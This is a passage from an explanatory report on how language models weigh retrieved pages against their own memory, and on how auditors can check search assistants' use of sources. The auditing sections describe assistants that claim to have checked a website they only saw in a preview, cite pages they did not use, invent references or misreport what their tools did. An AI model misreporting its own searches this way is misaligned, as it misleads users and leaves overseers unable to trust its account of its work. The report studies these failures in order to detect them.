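None of these rewards teaches a model when to reject what a page says. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a method that has the model answer each question both with and without the retrieved text. Training compares answers within each of these two groups and between them, so the model can learn when the text helps and when it hurts. It also gives extra weight to attempts that draw on memory, because models otherwise tend to follow the text.

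*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) presents TRACE, a method that uses a debate among models to produce training examples. A small model answers from a retrieved text while a stronger model criticises its answers and a third decides when to stop. The debate produces a record of right answers, tempting wrong ones, and points where the small model changed its answer. Training then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. The debate is used only for training, so it doesn't slow the finished model.

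Huang and colleagues compared several methods on ConFiQA, a benchmark that supplies either correct or altered passages. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over the benchmark's three question types.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, page right | Qwen2.5-7B, page wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, page right | Llama 3.1 8B, page wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no page | 28.0 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 |
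| Untrained, with page | 68.8 | 10.9 | 67.8 | 21.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3 | 24.2 | 80.1 | 38.8 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 | 78.0 | 47.0 |
| TRACE | 89.6 | 41.4 | 89.3 | 46.2 |

Compared with the untrained models, both methods improved accuracy on wrong pages without reducing it on right ones. A fairer comparison for Knowledgeable-R1 is with ordinary reinforcement learning, against which it lost one or two points on right pages and gained 8 to 13 on wrong ones. With Qwen, it would be more accurate overall on a mixture of such pages unless more than about 92% of them were right. With Llama, the threshold is about 79%. This is a better tradeoff than most fixed rules offer, but as Pham and Tran's decision model predicts, it still depends on how often pages are right.

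In TRACE, the trained Qwen model was right 41% of the time when given a misleading page, while the untrained model was right only 28% of the time with no page. Trusting memory more can't explain all of that difference. Training may have taught the models the benchmark's answer format, which matters when only an exact match counts. Many altered passages also still contain useful facts, because only one step in a chain is wrong. Some of the gain may therefore disappear on other material.

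TRACE did less well when useful passages were mixed with irrelevant ones, which is closer to what a search returns. On HotPotQA, the Llama model trained with TRACE scored 31%, compared with 37% for Knowledgeable-R1 and 35% for ordinary reinforcement learning. TRACE also leaves out training questions that neither memory nor the page can answer, so its models learn to choose between the two sources but get no practice in admitting that neither has the answer.

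### Amplifying the page while the model writes

Some methods leave the model as it is and change how it picks each token, the word or piece of a word that it writes next. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Contrastive decoding computes these scores twice, once with the retrieved page and once without it, and combines them:

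final score = (1 + a) × score with the page − a × score without the page

The number *a* sets how strongly the page's influence is amplified. For example, a model might retrieve Heathrow's page on liquids but still favour the old limit. Suppose "100 ml" scores 3.5 with the page and 5.0 without it, while "2 litres" scores 3.0 with the page and 1.0 without it. If *a* is 0.5, the final score for "100 ml" is 1.5 × 3.5 − 0.5 × 5.0 = 2.75, and for "2 litres" it is 1.5 × 3.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 4.0, so the model now gives the correct limit. If a forged page had produced the same scores, the same calculation would have made the model repeat the forgery.

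AdaCAD, an adaptive version, increases a when the page changes the model's predictions more. Pham and Tran tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on GRACE, the benchmark that keeps a question fixed and changes its context. On 267 wrong contexts for questions the model could answer from memory, the plain model gave a wrong answer 20% of the time, contrastive decoding with a fixed a 48%, and AdaCAD 70%. All three were right 11–13% of the time, so the plain model had mostly abstained, and amplification turned many of those abstentions into false claims. On correct contexts, though, AdaCAD had the best score of any method tested, at 66.8 compared with 55.7 for the plain model.

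AdaCAD cannot distinguish these situations. When the context was wrong, *a* averaged 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was not.

*FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adjusts *a* separately for each token, since a conflict usually affects only a name or a number. It estimates the conflict from the model's output, its internal state and the stability of its predictions between layers. On passages with swapped names and numbers, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 88% of the time with FIDES, 84% with AdaCAD and 70% with neither. The test counts repeating these false passages as success, while GRACE counts it as an error. Yu and colleagues say that FIDES can faithfully follow wrong evidence, so it suits documents that someone has already checked.

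*TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the two sets of probabilities more fairly, because it can favor either source. The model answers once from memory and once from 20 Wikipedia passages, and the method chooses between the answers using two measurements. The first is how plausible the model finds the retrieved answer without the passages. The second is how much the question raises that answer's probability when the passages are present, which discounts names that are merely prominent in the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen answers scored 42.6 for word overlap with the reference, averaged over two question sets, compared with 37.3 for memory alone and 36.3 for retrieval alone. The errors came from an ordinary keyword search rather than planted falsehoods, which makes the result more relevant to everyday use. But the method must pick one of the two answers, so it can't abstain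 when both are wrong.

### Copying and recall inside the model

Research on how models store and retrieve facts helps explain why these adjustments work. A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from earlier words to the current position, so they can copy a name from a page. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and much research treats them as the main store of recalled facts. Pham and Tran cite work by Ortu and colleagues that traces knowledge conflicts to competition between copying and recall. They also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found both answers represented inside a model that output only one. If that holds for larger models, a model whose answer omits a conflict may still contain the information needed to report it.

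The evidence for where facts are stored is less consistent. Researchers have changed a model's answers by editing feed-forward layers and by disabling individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. However, *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that different methods locate the same fact in different places, and that the place where a fact is stored may not be the best place to intervene. *SPARK* adds a small gate to every feed-forward layer, without trying to locate facts. Each gate turns its layer's contribution up or down as the model writes, and only the gates are trained, with a reward for faithful answers. This improved on competing methods by up to 3.49% on standard retrieval tasks, which is a modest gain.

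In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (October 2026), Lou, Hu and colleagues reported a simpler way to control whether a model answers from memory or from a passage it is given. They collected questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly after reading a false passage. They averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) at the last token of the prompt, separately for prompts with and without the passage, using the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. Adding a multiple of the difference between these averages to the activations while the model works pushes its answer towards memory, and subtracting it pushes the answer towards the passage.

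The effect varied among four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On passages with swapped names, pushing towards memory raised the share of memory-based answers from 33% to 81% for Gemma 2 and from 47% to 55% for Qwen3. The same direction, learned from these simple conflicts, also changed behaviour on other tasks. Pushing towards the page raised scores by 5 to 20 points on RGB, a test with deliberately false documents that the model is supposed to follow, and by 1.1 to 2.5 points on CRAG, whose passages come from real retrieval and are often long, dated or only partly relevant.

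Steering also damaged correct answers. On questions the models had answered correctly without a conflicting passage, steering towards memory turned 2 to 19% of the answers wrong, depending on the test, and steering towards the page turned 8 to 15% wrong. Like contrastive decoding, steering can adjust how much a model relies on each source, but it doesn't identify which source is right in each case. That estimate would have to come from elsewhere, such as the validity dates that helped large models reject lapsed advice.

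### From supplied passages to live search

The companies behind the most widely used assistants have published much less about how they train models to search than about how well the models perform. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 system card that it trained its models to browse well, but doesn't give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the training. Menick and colleagues described GopherCite in far more detail, including its rating instructions, training steps and failed variants, but their account is four years old. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether current assistants learn from rewards like those described here, or whether a habit such as citing a page the model didn't use comes from the training.

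GopherCite used live Google results in its tests, but it sent the user's question to Google unchanged and made no further searches. Researchers tested most of the later methods on passages they supplied themselves. Song and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing transfer with ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions that they hadn't used in training. Citation F1 for Llama 3 8B was 70 with Trust-Align and 57 with FRONT. But the Trust-Align model answered only 16% of the questions, while the published scores imply that the documents contained answers to about 31%.

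The tests by Liu and colleagues and by Pagadala and colleagues showed that search agents often fail before they read the right page. Training on supplied passages skips those steps, so it can teach a model to weigh a passage but not to find it. A reward for faithful search would have to cover the whole session, including the decision to search and whether the agent accurately reports which pages it couldn't open.

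On present evidence, training can make small models cite better, abstain more and resist false passages, which is evidence against the view that these faults are inherent in search. The results favour methods that weigh a page against the model's memory over methods that only increase the page's influence, except where someone has already vetted the documents. The evidence is much weaker for live search, where the gains from steering shrank to a point or two on realistic passages. To test whether training also works there, a laboratory could train two copies of a current search agent, one rewarded only for correct answers and the other also for supported claims, justified abstentions and accurate reports of its searches. Both would then use the live web to answer the same new questions, including some that no page answers. If the second copy made fewer false or unsupported claims without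 refusing more of the answerable questions, that would show developers can train models to use sources faithfully. If it improved mainly by refusing, the training would have made it more cautious but not more honest.

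## Auditing how models use sources

Developers who train a search agent to support its claims and report its searches accurately need a way to check whether it does. Users and regulators also need one that doesn't depend on the developer's word. Most published audits test only whether the cited pages support an answer. A full audit would also examine how the model found those pages, whether it used them, and whether it described its work truthfully.

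### Following one answer through the log

Suppose an assistant tells a traveller, "Heathrow allows containers of up to 2 litres. I checked the airport's website," and links to Heathrow's page. An auditor with full access could check this answer in six steps.

1. Save the session: the question, every query, the search results, the pages the model opened, any tool errors, the answer, the time and the model version. Keep a copy of each page's text as the model received it.
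2. Split the answer into claims. This one makes a claim about Heathrow's rule and another about the model's own work.
3. Decide which claims need a source. The rule does, while the evidence for the second claim is in the log.
4. Compare each sourced claim with the text it cites. Heathrow's page gives the 2-litre limit but makes an exception for flights to Australia, so a strict auditor would mark the claim as partly supported.
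5. Check the claim against the world, using evidence other than the cited page, such as a call to the airport.
6. Compare the model's account of its actions with the log. If the model saw only a preview in the search results, it didn't check the website.

Steps 4 and 5 need separate verdicts, because a single combined score would hide the difference between faithfulness and accuracy.

Saving pages can be difficult. Ahmed and colleagues managed to archive only 39 of their 87 official medical pages automatically. Hirsch and colleagues took page text from the research system's own log, which avoids problems with paywalls and later changes to pages, and they discarded any cited address that the system had never retrieved. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes saving each retrieval as an "evidence snapshot" containing the original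 query, any rewritten version, the results, and a record of which evidence the system selected or ignored. Few logs include that record, which an auditor looking for omissions would need most.

Auditors can also miss errors when they split an answer into claims. *GANDR* (2026), which checks citations in legal answers, warns that its check can't detect claims that the splitting software dropped. Hirsch and colleagues tested only running text, so they would miss a wrong number in a table. The failure rate also depends on which claims the auditor decides need a source. If 10 sentences lack support, the rate is 50% when 20 sentences need a source and 25% when 40 do.

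People can do all of this by hand, but slowly. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators went through 20 research sessions, each with about 155 actions and 286 claims. One pass took 25 to 50 hours. That is 10 to 20 seconds per action or claim, which leaves little time to reread a page. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators spent about ten minutes on each sentence. At that rate, the 286 claims in a single session would take one person nearly 48 hours.

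### Changing the evidence and asking again

To find out whether a model used the page it cites, an auditor has to change something and run the question again, because comparing the claim with the page can't show this.

| Change | If the answer changes | If it stays the same | Where the inference fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited page | The page contributed to the answer | The model had another basis, such as memory | Another page may state the same fact, or the model may drop a remembered answer for lack of confirmation |
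| Change one fact on the page | A model that repeats the new fact used the page | The model used memory or another source | The model may have read the page and found the new fact implausible |
| Change the question's date | A switch at the right time shows attention to whether the source still applies | The model ignored the date or gave a remembered answer both times | The model may not know when the rule changed |
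| Reorder the results | Position affected which page the model opened or believed | Order didn't matter for this question | An agent that ignores every page, or always abstains, also looks stable |
| Run the question closed-book | Search affected the answer | The model could have answered from memory | It may still have taken the answer from the page |

Removing a page is the crudest of these tests. *LiveBrowseComp* removed all the supporting documents and found that models did worse than they had with no search at all. So if a model stops giving an answer once the page is removed, the answer may still have come from memory, with the model using the page only to confirm it.

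Changing a fact in a source is more informative, because the model's new answer shows where it came from. Abbas and colleagues found that the change should be small and that the auditor has to make it in titles as well as in the text.

Each test also needs a comparison run in which nothing relevant changes, like the control Khan and Bhuyan added to the planted-word test. When they swapped in a passage from another question without planting any words in it, models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases. The control made almost no difference, but they couldn't have known that in advance.

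Khan and Bhuyan had the models always choose the most probable next token, so rerunning a question without edits gave an identical answer. Commercial assistants' answers vary from run to run. For *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same multiple-choice questions three times. With search on, two runs of the same question about social bias gave different answers 14.3% of the time. If an auditor edited a page and the answers to 20% of similar questions then changed, ordinary variation could account for most of those changes.

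The closed-book comparison is the easiest to run because it only requires switching search off. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested one model on the same prompts with and without search. The run without search cost $20 and the run with search cost $163, so repeating searches often enough to measure variation can be expensive.

The other tests require control over what the model reads. Developers and researchers who run open models have this control. Someone testing a commercial assistant from outside can edit only their own web pages, and the search engine may keep serving an old copy.

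### How far to trust a judge model

Judge models make large audits practical, but they make mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues' judge matched human labels exactly for 76% of sentences, while Ahmed and colleagues' judge was right about 92.5% of 200 answers. Their tasks differed in difficulty. The first judge compared each sentence with everything one agent in a research system had received, then chose among six labels. The second compared a short answer with a current and an outdated reference answer, then labelled it current, outdated or unclear.

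Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Hirsch and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. Their human annotators had a kappa of 0.71 with each other. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the two annotators initially agreed on 76% of answers, also with a kappa of 0.62, and a third person decided the 48 answers they disagreed on. So a judge that matches people 76% of the time may be doing about as well as another person would.

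Software can disagree with human annotators even when the annotators agree with each other. The two law-trained annotators for *GANDR* agreed on 88.5% of claims, but the software chose the same one of four labels for only 45.8% of those claims. It often recognised that a claim lacked support but misidentified the problem. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and a legal expert on whether citations in Chinese legal reports existed, matched their source and applied to the case. The legal subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the low agreement in *GANDR*.

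Judges also differ in strictness. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), the judges' agreement with one annotator ranged from 80.4% to 90.2%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient. Two audits of the same product could therefore report different error rates just because they used different judges.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts working alone were right about only 60.8% of claims from deep research reports, although they felt confident. They did better when they reviewed a software agent's verdicts and reasons, and they often rejected its mistakes. Asking people which report they prefer doesn't replace checking the claims. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that experts who ranked whole reports agreed with each other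 55% of the time. The benchmark they examined also gives a citation half credit when only the source's title is available, though a title rarely shows whether the source supports the claim.

If an auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple arithmetic can correct the overall rate. Suppose a report makes 100 claims and 20 are unsupported. The judge catches 80% of those, which is 16, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 80, which is 8. It flags 24 claims in total, so the uncorrected rate is 24%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by writing the flagged share as the sum of these two groups and solving for the true rate:

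true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, or 20%. The correction fixes the overall rate but not the individual verdicts. A third of the flagged claims are in fact supported, and 4 unsupported claims went unflagged.

The judge in this example is right about 88 of the 100 claims, only 8 more than a judge that approved everything. An overall agreement figure such as 76% or 92.5% can't go into the formula because it doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, so audits should report each separately.

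The correction is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The same 24 flags would imply that 25% of claims were unsupported if that rate were 5%, and 14% if it were 15%. An auditor who hand-checked 40 supported claims and found four false alarms couldn't rule out either rate.

The problem is worse with a weak judge, because the formula divides by the gap between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate, which is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this gap for judges grading biology answers. For one judge, Mistral Large, the gap was 0.38 on answers by a Qwen model and only 0.09 on answers by a Gemma model. Error rates measured on one system may therefore be wrong for another, and Fiedler found a case where reusing them ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

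When a judge finds no errors, no formula can recover the true error rate from its count. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, describes a judge that reported no errors in one dataset. A judge that misses most errors can report zero whether errors are rare or common, so only human checks can establish which is the case.

### What outside auditors can see

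An outside auditor can test either the product people use or the application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model directly. The API is cheaper and gives more control over settings, but it often behaves differently from the product.

Encarnación and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with the API version of the same model on 401 questions about bias and safety. With search on, only 4% of the web addresses cited by either version were cited by both. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 shopping questions to chatbots and, moments after each answer, to the matching APIs. The two versions shared an average of 12.0% of their cited sites for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

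Part of this gap would exist even between two runs of the same product. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieve substantially different sources, especially for smaller communities. It recommends repeating every query and reporting how much the sources vary. Variation between runs doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because Encarnación and colleagues found that answers from the website and the API disagreed more often than repeated answers from either one.

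A model's API and the chatbot product built on it also differ without search. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven systems from three companies on nine benchmarks. APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and imitating the products' hidden instructions and settings didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers could only match each product to the API model with the closest name. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health answers, also warns that an auditor can't confirm that the two are the same model. An API audit is therefore weak evidence about the pages that the product's users see, though it is reasonable evidence about the model.

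Neither the API nor the web interface shows the whole search. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, OpenAI's API returns both the pages it found and the ones it cited, while Gemini's returns only the sources used in the answer. ChatGPT's website doesn't show logged-out users which model answered. The researchers recovered some search activity from the data sent to the browser, but that data can't show why the system did or didn't search. Wang and colleagues couldn't turn off search in Gemini's interface, so their "no search" condition depended on the model following an instruction not to search.

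Repeating an outside audit later is even harder because pages, search rankings and models all change. Publishing the saved pages would help, but *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) withholds its full logs and page text to respect search providers' policies and other people's content rights. Other researchers can rerun its code, but they will be searching a web that has changed since the study.

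Published questions can also enter the training data of later models. If the models then answer from memory, a search test no longer measures search. Auditors can write new questions every day, as Suzgun and colleagues did, or keep some private, but then nobody else can repeat the same test. Running every question closed-book as well at least shows how many answers the model already knows.

Companies use these weaknesses to dismiss unwelcome results. When Oumi tested AI Overviews, Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another on an old benchmark. In Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called Google's complaint that the questions were unrepresentative "somewhat valid". But he defended testing through the ordinary interface as "the only option we have", since such products don't usually give researchers more controlled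 access. The test was imperfect, as Google says, but Google could remove much of the uncertainty by giving researchers better access.

### New rules on access and disclosure

Regulators have begun to require some access. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under EU law on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to health, elections and fundamental rights.

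*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation also brings independent audits and two routes to data. Approved researchers can request internal data to study society-wide risks, and a wider group can collect publicly accessible data from the interface. The first route could in principle give researchers access to search logs, if they can show that misused sources contribute to such a risk. An early request from AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, instead sought data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview.

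It isn't clear how far the new duties extend. Vermeulen and Lemoine call ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because its chat function doesn't always search the web, and they think it remains open whether that function will ever be designated separately. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess it anyway as a related system. This gap matters to auditors because the duties may not cover cases where ChatGPT answers from memory when it should have searched.

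In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used competition law to impose new duties on Google on 3 June 2026 (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Its final decision lists ineffective attribution of publishers' content among the problems it wanted to address. According to a summary by the CMA (2026), Google must explain how it monitors the accuracy of attribution, how it approaches factuality, and how publishers can report wrong or missing credits. These explanations should make Google's methods easier to judge, but they won't let a reader check whether the model behind a particular answer opened the page it cites.

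A useful disclosure would be a short record attached to each answer, listing the queries, the pages opened and any tool errors. A company could show this record on request and give auditors the full version, with copies of the pages, for a random sample of sessions. Users' questions can be very personal, so the company would need to get their consent or carefully remove identifying details from the sample.

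### Which audit finds which failure

| Failure | Best test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't search when it should have | Read the log and check the answer against the world | The log |
| It invented a reference | Open the link and look for the page among those retrieved | The answer, and preferably the log |
| It misread a page or went beyond it | Compare each claim with the saved text | Page copies |
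| It believed a false or outdated page | Check the world separately, then vary the date | Independent evidence |
| It favoured the first result | Reorder the results | Control over the search tool |
| It cited a page it didn't use | Change one fact on the page | Control over the page text |
| It misreported what a tool did | Compare the statement with the log | The log |

Some failures escape all of these tests. When the model's memory and a retrieved page agree, no test can cleanly establish which one produced the answer. Omissions are hard to catch because most audits start from what the answer states. An auditor could read the retrieved pages the answer ignored and judge whether any would have changed a reader's mind, but this is slow, and a page the model never found won't be in the log. A false claim that appears across the web may also pass the check against the world, particularly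 if the judge model searches the same web. An auditor also can't tell from a log whether a model meant to mislead.

The evidence supports outside auditors' claims that testing the public product can expose unsupported statements but that they can't find the causes without better access. A company could find out how much that access matters by letting an independent group audit the same random sample of sessions twice, first using only what users saw and then using the full logs and page copies. If the group found the same failures both times, public testing would be enough. If it found many skipped searches, unread pages or false reports only in the second audit, regulators would have good reason to require access to logs.
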